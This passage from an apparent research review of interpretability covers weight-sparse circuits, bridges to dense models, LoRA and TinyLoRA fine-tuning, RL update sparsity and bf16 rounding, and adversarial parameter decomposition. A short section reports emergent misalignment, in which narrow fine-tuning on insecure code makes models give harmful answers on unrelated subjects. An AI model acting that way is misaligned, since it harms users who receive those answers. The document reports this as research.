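About 85% of the nonzero weights in Gao's model, and 90% in Drori's, have no robust description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim include the zeros when they write that most parameters in these models can be explained. In a model that is 99% sparse, 990 of every 1,000 parameters are zero and need no explanation, and one or two of the remaining ten have a robust description.

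Some of the others probably have roles that the descriptions can't express. The functions use only nearby tokens, so they can't capture features such as whether a phrase refers to a person. One weight in a string-closing circuit stops the model from predicting a closing quote too early. The best description based only on the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. Letting the functions use tokens up to eight positions back raised the score to 0.83.

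We can also know when a weight matters without knowing what it computes. The weight for "import" and "from" might make a module name more likely or suppress something else, and its description would be the same in both cases.

Looking at several weights together gives a better idea of what a neuron does. In Drori's sparse model, one neuron responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced". Of the 20 input weights with the strongest effects, six raise its activation for such verbs, and three lower it for verbs of thinking, such as "believed". Others affect its response to "would" and "could", to punctuation or to particular words. Someone who looked only at when the neuron is active would miss that it separates speech from thought. The neuron has 66 more input weights, but their effects were too small to analyse.

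### From sparse models to dense ones

Nearly all the models people use are dense, so an explanation of a sparse model is more useful if it also helps explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model together with bridges to an existing dense model. A bridge before every attention step and every MLP translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. During training, the computation sometimes starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other, with the goal of matching the dense model's own predictions.

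They then changed a single channel in the sparse model and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense one. In a string that opened with a double quote, they set the channel for quote type to the value it takes for a single quote. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second test, they changed a channel that tracks whether a line begins with a word like "while". This made the dense model more likely to end the line with a colon, but the effect was weaker.

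Both examples were hand-picked, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. The results show that researchers can use a sparse model to find effective changes to a dense model, but the dense model may still do the task differently from the sparse one. Drori also trained bridges but didn't use them in any of the experiments.

Later comparisons found only partial agreement between sparse and dense circuits. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to make an existing model's attention sparse through extra training. GPT-2's attention patterns before and after this training overlapped more than expected by chance, but not much more. The training reorganises the computation, so an explanation of the new model doesn't fully explain the old one.

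Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse models with about 416 million total parameters to predict steps in simple logical proofs. The connections in the dense model had low, sometimes close to random, overlap with those in a model that was 75% zeros. The attention heads seemed to match much better, but most of that agreement disappeared when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally important heads at random. The low overlap makes it risky to assume that a circuit found in a sparse model is also present in a dense one, though it doesn't prove that the two models use different algorithms, since parts in different places can do the same job.

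In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from the dense model's own weights and approximate a dense matrix as the product of two sparse ones. This creates intermediate units that each read from a few inputs and write to a few outputs. A unit with ten inputs and ten outputs needs only 20 numbers but helps approximate 100 entries of the original matrix, so a fairly small number of connections can approximate a dense matrix.

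They used this method on models with up to 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one matrix at a time in the larger ones. In the smallest GPT-2, they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices, then retrained the nonzero values to correct the accumulated errors. When they replaced a single matrix, the resulting circuits generally needed fewer connections than those from competing methods to reach the same accuracy. We can't tell from the number of connections whether people can understand these circuits as easily as the string-closing one.

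### The cost of sparsity

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, both in training and in use. Modern processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, but the nonzero weights are scattered. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the units that multiply blocks, but only about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for scattered weights couldn't be as efficient as one designed for dense weights, because it would need extra space for wiring. They think it unlikely that anyone will ever train a leading model this way. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, an online note about the project, calls the inefficiency "terrible" and treats the need to train special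 models as a drawback worth accepting for clean circuits.

Gao and colleagues also could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists this as a challenge. In the more complex tasks, some nodes already served several purposes at once. Gao and colleagues hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, or to save computation by training a sparse model with bridges on one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception. They accept that capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

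Limiting the activations instead of the weights may be more efficient. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can be active at once. They estimate that an MLP with 8 active neurons needs to be only about 2.3 times as wide as one with 64 to reach the same loss. In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons gave the right next token at least 95% of its original probability, and the median circuit size was 12 neurons. But each of these circuits explains one prediction on one prompt, while the string-closing circuit covers a whole task. The neurons also keep dense connections, so their weights are no easier to trace than those of an ordinary model.

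## How much behaviour can a change to a few parameters alter?

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a narrower task. It can change a model's behaviour a great deal even when very few parameters are trained. In a 2026 experiment, training 13 parameters raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on school maths problems from 76% to 91%. Most of the model's ability to do maths may already have been in the other seven billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that the 13 contain that ability.

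### Updates made of two thin matrices

Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust every weight. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, that is about 16.8 million numbers. *LoRA* (2021), short for "low-rank adaptation", introduced a way to train far fewer. It keeps the original matrix *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The researcher chooses *r*, the rank of the update, and training changes only *B* and *A*, which together have *r*(*d* + *k*) entries. At rank 1, with *d* and *k* both 4,096, they have 8,192 entries, or one for every 2,048 in the original matrix.

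Suppose a rank-1 update *BA* is the product of the column *B* = (3, 1) and the row *A* = (1, 2). For the input (1, 1), *A* gives 1 + 2 = 3, so the update adds 3 × (3, 1) = (9, 3) to the output. For any input, the update adds a multiple of (3, 1). *BA* has the entries 3, 6, 1 and 2, so it changes all four weights of a 2 × 2 matrix. In the same way, a rank-1 update can change all 16.8 million weights of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, although training sets only 8,192 numbers.

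On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, this method trained up to 10,000 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning and performed about as well.

### Intrinsic dimension

Researchers can restrict training even more by picking a few random directions in the space of all parameters and training only how far to move along each. With three directions, training sets just three numbers, though each one shifts every parameter. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of random directions with which training still succeeds, which usually means reaching 90% of the score from full fine-tuning.

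In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta needed only 200 directions to reach that level with RoBERTa, an early language model, on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The threshold is lenient here because about two-thirds of the pairs match, so a model that always answered yes would be right that often.

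They also found that intrinsic dimension falls during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and tends to be lower for larger models. It therefore depends on the starting model as well as the task. It also depends on the training examples. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) studies two Gemma 3 models learning school maths and links more effective styles of worked solution to a lower intrinsic dimension.

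### Training 13 numbers

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went below the minimum size of a LoRA update. (John Morris also led the study that measured memorisation with random tokens.) Their method, TinyLoRA, uses this update:

*W*′ = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + … + *v*ᵤ*P*ᵤ)*V*ᵀ

*U*, Σ and *V* come from the original matrix and describe the two directions in which it acts most strongly. Each *P* is a fixed 2 × 2 matrix of random numbers. Training sets only the *v*s, which several matrices can share. The paper's main model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, has 196 matrices of the kinds adapted. The paper's counts fit one *v* for each group of up to 16 matrices, which makes 13 groups. Each trained number would then scale one fixed change to the matrices in its group.

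Morris and colleagues trained the model on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school maths problems, in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict given solutions token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Training just 13 numbers with RL raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while SFT raised it only to 83%. With 120 numbers, RL reached 95% and SFT 84%. They think SFT needs larger updates because it makes the model absorb every detail of the given solutions, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer.

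They also trained the model with RL on a harder set of problems and gave it six tests. The table shows its scores on three of the tests and its average over all six.

| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

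On average, 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and 196 gave 87%.

The first row raises a doubt about the headline result. Before any training, the model scores 88.2% on GSM8K here but 76% in the first experiment. Morris and colleagues took the higher figure from an earlier paper, which may have used different prompts or a different way of checking answers. If so, up to 12 of the 15 points the model gained in the first experiment could come from learning to present its answers in the expected way. The harder tests are better evidence, though presentation could affect those scores too, and AIME has only 30 problems.

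The result also depends heavily on the model. Meta's Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters and needed about 500 to reach 85% on GSM8K. Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many as Llama models for the same performance, perhaps because their pretraining data included similar problems. Larger Qwen models needed fewer than smaller ones. All the tests were in maths, and Morris and colleagues don't claim the result holds outside maths.

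No other group seems to have repeated the experiment directly. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to derive guarantees about performance on new problems from the small size of an update. A small update can support such guarantees because it has little room to store individual answers. The experiment's thirteen 16-bit numbers have 208 bits, far too few to hold the answers to 7,500 problems, so whatever the model gained must apply to many problems at once.

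### Does reinforcement learning change only a few weights?

LoRA and TinyLoRA limit the size of an update by design. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied models whose developers had let training change every weight. They compared published checkpoints from before and after training, counting a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by at most 0.00001. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged after RL, compared with only 6% to 15% after SFT.

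How many weights change seems to depend more on the training text than on the method. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while DPO, which learns from preferred and rejected answers, left only about 7% unchanged when the answers were unlike the model's own.

The RL updates that Mukherjee and colleagues analysed were sparse, but they had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank and were spread over nearly all the matrices. A sparse matrix can have high rank. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has only 4,096 nonzero entries, yet no product of thinner matrices can equal it.

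To test whether the unchanged weights mattered for learning, researchers repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. One of the new models scored 72.2% on MATH500, compared with 69.8% for its original counterpart, and in both repeats every weight ended within 0.0001 of its final value in the original run. The other weights didn't need to change during training, although the model still used them to compute its outputs.

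Part of the sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the possible values near 0.05 are about 0.00024 apart. At a typical learning rate for RL, one training step moves a weight by roughly 0.000003. A weight that starts at one of these values needs about 40 such steps in the same direction to get halfway to the next value, where its rounded value changes. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that training computed a nonzero change for about 99% of weights at each step, but that about 99% kept the same value after rounding. The small changes add up in a more precise copy of the weights that the training program also keeps.

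In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the sparsity again with a tolerance that scales with each weight, and found that 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same after RL. Most of the sparsity disappeared at a higher learning rate. They also cite a 2025 result by Shenfeld and colleagues that most of it disappears with 32-bit weights.

Rounding can't be the whole explanation, since small changes in the precise copy of the weights could eventually add up and become visible everywhere. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms, and found that the changed weights overlapped more than expected by chance. RL therefore seems to move most weights very slightly and favour certain regions of each matrix.

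Very small changes to many weights can have a large effect on behaviour. In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, Gao and Gao (2026) trained a model for one step on 64 logic puzzles, at a learning rate that moves a typical weight by about a millionth. When the model ran with 32-bit weights, this step raised its accuracy from 17% to 84%. The copy with rounded weights was still at 19% after three steps. The step probably changed how the model used an ability it already had, since one step can hardly have taught it logic.

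### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

A small update can also change behaviour far outside the training task. Some models trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, start to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and in 2025 Turner and colleagues reported that a rank-1 update is enough to cause it.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that larger updates to Qwen2.5-32B had narrower effects. As the update's rank rose from 1 to 64, broad misbehaviour fell close to zero. The model also answered more questions with code instead of prose, but this doesn't explain the fall, because the rate of misbehaviour among coherent prose answers also dropped, from 15.8% to 3.1%.

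A rank-1 update may be too small to encode the details of writing insecure code, so training may instead produce a general shift the model can already make, such as acting like a malicious character. A larger update can encode the narrow task itself. This is only one possible explanation, and the pattern didn't recur in the 14-billion-parameter version of the model.

### Selecting an ability or learning one

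A small update may select an ability that the other parameters already hold, much as a 13-digit ISBN picks out one book among millions without indicating the book's length. In that case, the size of the update reflects how much information it takes to select the ability, not how much it takes to store it. Morris and colleagues suggest something like this for their own result. The model may already have the knowledge to solve the problems, so training only has to change its style, for example by making it write longer solutions.

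Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, looked for signs of selection in model outputs by comparing three models with four versions of them trained by RL on maths. Given the same preceding text, a trained version's most likely next token differed from the original's at only 1.0% to 4.1% of positions, mostly where the original's prediction was uncertain. Where they differed, the trained version's top token was typically the original's second or third most likely. It fell outside the original's top five at no more than 0.12% of positions.

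The researchers then let the original model write answers, but replaced its token with the trained model's choice wherever the two differed. This matched the trained model's accuracy exactly. But the procedure reproduces the trained model's answers token by token, so the match is weaker evidence than the rarity of the differences.

Rare differences could still add up to something new. If 2% of the tokens in a 500-token answer differ, and the original model gives each of those ten tokens a probability of 20%, it will choose all ten only about once in ten million attempts. But it may not need all ten to solve the problem. Akgül and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that models solve more problems before RL than after it when given enough attempts at each. On those problems, RL seems mainly to have made correct answers more frequent.

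### A test with random facts

New random facts give a cleaner test, because no model can have learned them already. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained LoRA updates to memorise random tokens. In a model with 2.2 million parameters, the updates stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. At 3.4 bits each, 13 parameters would store about 44 bits, or the birthdays of five people. This is a long extrapolation, because the smallest update they tested had 12,288 parameters. So a model can't learn much new information through so few parameters.

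By contrast, a rank-1 update to one large matrix has 8,192 numbers, which could hold about 2,000 birthdays at 2 bits per parameter. Such an update could teach the model a good deal, so low rank alone doesn't show that an update only selects behaviour the model already had.

Another test is to apply the same kind of update to a model whose other parameters are random. Tan and colleagues trained LoRA updates to store random tokens. Once training could also set the overall scale of the output scores, an update stored 3.23 bits per parameter in a random model and 2.96 in a pretrained one, so pretraining gave no advantage. If an update improves maths in a pretrained model but not in a random one, the pretrained parameters must supply part of the ability. The differences between Qwen and Llama already suggest that the effect of training a few parameters depends on the model's other parameters.

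The effect of a small update also depends on the training method. Tan and colleagues trained LoRA updates of equal size with SFT and with RL on a task where a small model reads an answer from the prompt. They mixed in questions about secret codes, whose answers appeared only as training targets. SFT stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% in the eight-digit ones, while RL stored none. RL can reward only answers that the model produces, and the model never produced a correct eight-digit code. It wrote 1,536 answers for each two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the training data, and at most ten per code were right.

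RL can still store some information when the model often succeeds. The same model could already solve 77% of a set of three-digit additions. RL and SFT both raised this to about 94%, but RL stored about 57 bits specific to its training examples, compared with about 193 for SFT. These tests covered only one model, with half a billion parameters, so RL might store more with a larger model or a more informative reward.

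Selecting and learning also overlap. Suppose a model can read a word problem and add, but rarely writes out the steps in between. An update that makes it write them out adds no new fact or rule, yet the model will solve problems it used to fail. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on whether "ability" means what the model usually does or what it could already do with the right prompt.

### What the difference between two checkpoints leaves out

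Subtracting one checkpoint of a model from a later one shows which matrices changed, by how much and with what rank. Comparing these differences across separate training runs shows whether the runs changed the same weights. The length of a difference in bits is an upper limit on how much new information the training can have added. Adding only part of the difference to the earlier checkpoint can show which part a change in behaviour depends on.

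But the difference between the weights before and after training leaves out the weights that stayed the same, which may produce most of the model's behaviour. It also leaves out changes that cancelled out during training. In one of Mukherjee and colleagues' runs, about 8% of the weights received such changes. They describe another 72% as never updated, but many of these may have received changes that were too small to remain after rounding.

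The size of a parameter change is a poor predictor of its effect on behaviour. Rescaling ReLU neurons can change the parameters greatly without changing behaviour, whereas changes of about a millionth per weight raised accuracy on Gao and Gao's puzzles by 67 percentage points.

A model's behaviour can also depend on which copy of its weights is used. RL training programs usually keep precise 32-bit weights and generate answers with a rounded copy. No weight differs between the two by more than half a rounding step, but Gao and Gao found that the precise copy can score 12 to 50 points lower. Someone who saves the precise copy and compares it with the original model may therefore be studying a model that behaves quite differently from the one that earned the rewards.

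## Can the parameters be separated into parts that each do one job?

Parameter decomposition writes each of a model's trained weight matrices as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents. Each subcomponent is a column times a row, the same form as a rank-1 LoRA update. The method looks for a sum in which the model needs only a few subcomponents to process any given input. A well-chosen subcomponent might do only one job, whereas a single weight or neuron usually contributes to many.

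The 67-million-parameter transformer from the start of this report was trained for this purpose. In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues, led from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, split the model's attention and MLP matrices into about 10,000 working subcomponents. At a typical token, 205 of them are enough to roughly approximate the model's prediction, though choosing the wrong subcomponents to remove can break the approximation.

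### One matrix, two jobs

Take a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (3, 1) and (4, −2). It turns the input (1, 1) into (4, 2) and the input (1, −1) into (2, 6), and all four weights contribute both times. We can write it as a sum of two rank-one parts in many ways, including A + B and C + D:

| Part | Column | Row | Rows of the resulting matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) and (1, 1) |
| B | (1, 3) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) and (3, −3) |
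| C | (3, 4) | (1, 0) | (3, 0) and (4, 0) |
| D | (1, −2) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) and (0, −2) |

For the input (1, 1), A's row gives 1 + 1 = 2, so A outputs 2 × (2, 1) = (4, 2). B's row gives 1 − 1 = 0, so B adds nothing, and we can remove all or part of it without changing the output. For (1, −1), A adds nothing and the whole output comes from B. The best split depends on the data as well as the weights. If the model receives only these kinds of input, A + B is better, because each input needs one part instead of two. If the inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1), C + D would be better.

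A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, which lets the method separate mechanisms that share dimensions through superposition. But this also allows a decomposition that is just a lookup table, with one part for each input. Suppose the inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). We could use C for the first, D for the second and A for the third, and add a fourth part, −A, that no input needs, so that the parts still sum to the original matrix. Each input then gets exactly the right output from one part. We can expose the problem by leaving C and D on for the input (1, 1). They add another (4, 2), and the output doubles to (8, 4). A good decomposition has to give the right output whichever unneeded parts are left on.

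### Three versions of the method

Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in 2025. Each of their parts contained as many numbers as the model has parameters, so ten thousand parts for this transformer's 28 million non-embedding parameters would take 280 billion numbers. They identified the parts an input used from attributions, which estimate how strongly one quantity influences another. These estimates can be far off, for example when an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token.

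Stochastic parameter decomposition, also from 2025, dealt with both problems. It made each part a rank-one component of a single matrix, which takes far less memory. It also replaced attributions with a trained network that predicts which parts the model needs for a given input, and tested the predictions by removing random amounts of the others. Researchers used it mostly on toy models, and once on a single layer of the smallest GPT-2. When Bushnaq's group tried it on larger models, random removal was too weak a test because it rarely produces the most damaging combination.

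The 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition, searches for damaging combinations and trains the parts to withstand them. It also penalises a subcomponent for doing several unrelated jobs. A smaller change fixed a flaw in the 2025 method, which had let a part's strength fall slightly below zero, making training unstable and causing some parts to split unnecessarily.

### Which parts does an input need?

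Bushnaq and colleagues want a decomposition to meet four requirements:

- It is faithful to the parameters, so the parts add up to the original weights.
- It is minimal, so each input needs as few parts as possible.
- It is faithful to the mechanism, so the needed parts give the right output whichever of the other parts remain.
- It is simple, so each part contains as little machinery as possible.

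They guarantee the first by including a remainder, Δ, for whatever the subcomponents miss:

*W* = *U*₁*V*₁ᵀ + *U*₂*V*₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each *U* is a column, which sets what the subcomponent writes, and each *V*ᵀ is a row, which sets what it reads.

Each subcomponent has a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1 at each token position. A value of 1 means that removing any of the subcomponent would change the model's output there, and 0 means that removing any amount of it would leave the output unchanged. Two subcomponents that cancel each other out both count as necessary.

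A second neural network predicts these values from the model's activations. Judging by its dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model. If computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, training this network alone took about twice as much computation as training the model, which is still much less than weight-sparse training requires.

To test the predictions, the researchers multiply each subcomponent by a mask:

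mask = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *r*

Here *r* is any number from 0 to 1. If *g* is 1, the mask is 1 whatever *r* is, so the subcomponent stays fully on. If *g* is 0, the mask equals *r*. If *g* is 0.4 and *r* is 0.5, the mask is 0.7. The remainder Δ always has an importance of 0, so the model should work with or without it.

Training adjusts the subcomponents and the predicting network together to minimise a weighted sum of five terms:

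| Term | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Random masks | KL(original, masked), with each *r* drawn at random | 0.5 |
| Adversarial masks | the largest KL(original, masked) that a search over *r* can find | 0.5 |
| Importance | sum of *g*^*p* over all subcomponents | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | sum of *g*^*p* × log₂(1 + *s*) over all subcomponents | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | average squared entry of Δ | 10,000,000 |

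The third and fourth terms are averages over token positions, and *s* is the sum of a subcomponent's *g*^*p* over all positions in the batch. The first two terms keep the decomposition faithful to the mechanism, the third makes it minimal, the fourth keeps the parts simple, and the last keeps the remainder small.

The exponent *p* starts at 2, which makes training easier, and falls to 0.4 as training proceeds. At 2, ten subcomponents with an importance of 0.1 each add a total of 0.1 to the penalty, while one subcomponent with an importance of 1 adds 1. At 0.4, the ten add about 4, so relying fully on one subcomponent gives a lower penalty.

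The frequency term discourages merging two unrelated mechanisms into one subcomponent, which is sometimes possible because their sum can still be a rank-one matrix. Suppose each mechanism is needed at four positions in a batch, with no overlap. The importance term is 8 whether they are separate or merged, so it gives no reason to separate them. The frequency term is 2 × 4 × log₂5 = 18.6 for two subcomponents and 8 × log₂9 = 25.4 for a merged one. The researchers added this term after finding subcomponents that seemed to do one job when their reading was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. They don't claim it is the best way to measure simplicity.

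### What 205 parts can reproduce

The method had 38,912 subcomponents available across the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices. It used 9,972 of them, counting only those with an average importance above one in a million. The decomposition doesn't cover the embedding table, so it leaves out more than half of the model's parameters.

| Subcomponents switched on (without Δ) | Loss | Share of training that reaches this loss |
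|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The fourth row, with about 205 subcomponents per token, has a loss of 2.94. This corresponds to giving each true next token a probability of one in 19, compared with one in 15 for the original model. The original had already reached 2.94 after 12% of its training, because most of the improvement comes early. An untrained model scores about 10.8, so the loss fell by nearly 8 in the first 12% of training and by only 0.23 in the remaining 88%. Even the step from 2.72 to 2.71 took 18% of the training. So the 205 subcomponents recover most of what lowers the loss quickly, such as common words and simple grammar, but probably miss much of what the model learned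 later.

The third row also suggests that some parts labelled as unneeded do useful work. Switching them back on at random strengths lowers the loss from 2.94 to 2.84.

Few other methods have a comparable figure. An earlier method recovered 10% of the training compute when it replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4 with combinations of 16 million learned features. Bushnaq and colleagues used a far smaller model but replaced all its layers at once, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better.

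### What an adversary can still break

Random masks are an easy test to pass because small effects tend to cancel. Suppose 1,000 unneeded parts each change a token's score by 0.01, with half raising it and half lowering it. With random masks, the total change is typically about 0.09. An adversary that keeps the 500 parts that raise the score and removes the rest changes it by 5.

One could object that this is unfair. A model with superposition always has some interference from mechanisms it isn't using, and hardly anyone would want to remove exactly the parts whose interference happens to be negative on one sentence. To make the test more realistic, Bushnaq and colleagues require the adversary to use the same *r* for a given subcomponent throughout a batch of 128 passages. It can then do well only by finding removals that cause damage in many places. It improves them step by step, and the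 damage grows quickly with the number of steps:

| Steps taken by the adversary | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps, the model still writes text that isn't complete nonsense. After 160, its predictions are much further from the original's than a uniform distribution over the vocabulary would be, although the adversary has only weakened parts that the method labels as unnecessary. The batch has about 65,000 token positions and the adversary can set about 39,000 values, so it can't be exploiting a separate accident at each position. The labels must be wrong in some more general way, at least for some combinations of parts.

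The researchers think a decomposition could be considerably more robust than this one. They don't know how robust it has to be, and suggest deciding based on which parts people would want to remove in practice. For example, if someone removes the parts that matter for biology, the model should still behave normally on everything else, but it doesn't have to do so after every other possible removal.

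Robustness also determines whether explanations of single inputs can be combined. If one set of parts explains the model's output on one sentence and another set explains its output on a second, switching on both sets should still give the right output on both sentences. The lookup table made from A, C and D fails this test because each entry interferes with the others.

### How long is the description?

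A subcomponent of an attention matrix has a column and a row of 768 numbers each, or 1,536 in total. A subcomponent of an MLP matrix has 3,840, because either its column or its row has 3,072 numbers. The 9,972 subcomponents in use therefore contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on how many belong to each kind of matrix, compared with 28 million in the matrices they replace.

The reported counts are detailed enough to do the calculation exactly for the second layer. It uses 386 attention subcomponents and 462 MLP subcomponents, which contain 2.4 million numbers, a third of the layer's 7.1 million. But this layer has by far the fewest subcomponents. The first and last layers use 3,709 and 3,472, and with the same mix of kinds, each would need more numbers than its original matrices. If every layer had that mix, the total would be 27.8 million. These figures also leave out the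 remainder Δ, which makes the description exact, and the network that predicts which parts to use.

The decomposition reduces how much one has to look at for any one prediction, though it doesn't make the whole model much shorter to write down. The 205 subcomponents used at a typical token contain 0.3 to 0.8 million numbers, or 1% to 3% of the 28 million.

A computation that uses few parts can still be complicated. Two subcomponents in an MLP may affect the same neuron, where the nonlinear function makes the effect of each depend on the other. Bushnaq and colleagues penalise the number of parts in use because nobody has a good general way to measure the complexity of the computation itself. In a preliminary check, the subcomponents' interactions at the neurons were simpler than they could have been.

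### Why "her" follows "lost"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out how, the researchers searched for the subcomponents that this prediction needs, again testing the others with random and adversarial masks, and ended up with 150.

They then estimated how strongly each of these influences the others and the output, and found two main routes. In the first, subcomponents in the first layer's MLP respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries a signal of femaleness from there to the position of "lost". Removing one subcomponent at the end of this route changes the model's top prediction to "his". In the second, subcomponents in the MLPs detect that "lost" is a verb and make pronouns more likely.

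Without the adversary, the same search finds only six subcomponents, and nearly all of them are among the most influential in the two routes. The table shows the probability of "her" with each set.

| Subcomponents kept | Only these switched on | Others at random strengths | Others set by an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The set of six also works after "The lady lost", but it predicts "her" with much more confidence than the full model does, probably because it lacks the parts that make other words likely. The adversary uses those same parts to destroy the prediction. Drori found similarly misleading circuits in weight-sparse models, and Bushnaq and colleagues think that most published methods for finding circuits share the problem. The set of 150 is better but still incomplete. It gives "her" a probability of 1.000, so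 it doesn't explain why the full model is so much less certain.

Changing "princess" to "prince" gives a set of 160 subcomponents, which includes 95 of the 150 from the princess sentence at the same positions. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with the six main subcomponents for "prince", the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts "his" by default, unless it detects a female subject.

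These diagrams of influence aren't complete explanations even when they include every part. Each link is a single number that applies to one prompt, and the links alone aren't enough to calculate the model's output.

### Attention that spans several heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, but heads in the same layer can share a job. This model has six heads in each layer, and a query or key subcomponent can act in all of them at once. Each attention score is then a sum over pairs, one query subcomponent *q* with one key subcomponent *k*:

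score = sum over all pairs of (*x* · *V*_*q*) × (*U*_*q* · *U*_*k*) × (*V*_*k* · *y*)

The first factor is how strongly *q* reads the current position's vector *x*, the middle one is how well *q* and *k* match, and the last is how strongly *k* reads the earlier position's vector *y*. The match also depends on the distance between the positions. The second layer has 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use, which makes 720 pairs.

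One pair of subcomponents, a query and a key, makes the model attend to the most recent tokens. The method marks the query subcomponent as needed at 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent at 99.8%. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had much of it. Removing any of the other query subcomponents had no noticeable effect on average attention. This is good evidence that the job belongs to the pair and not to one head, even though one head in this layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token and would be labelled the "previous-token head" in an analysis by heads.

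The same query subcomponent also works with a second key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to the most recent boundary in the text, over a different range in each head. The model could use this to keep track of open brackets and lists.

A third case shows that a subcomponent can be active without being needed. One query subcomponent is strongly active on most verbs such as "is" and "seems", but removing it usually matters only when the verb follows "it" or "there", as in "there is a problem". After "she", no key matches the query, so removing the subcomponent makes little difference. The matching is also crude, and can connect a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

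### Rewriting one part by hand

If a subcomponent does one job, changing it should change only that job. The researchers found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. They replaced the column of one of these subcomponents with the direction that makes the letter "o" more likely. The edited model tends to turn emoticons into surprised faces, such as ":o".

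Goodfire's *Paper Summary* calls this edit "brain surgery" that needs no training and presents it as evidence that the method finds real mechanisms inside the model. The edit itself needed no training, but finding the subcomponent required decomposing the whole model first.

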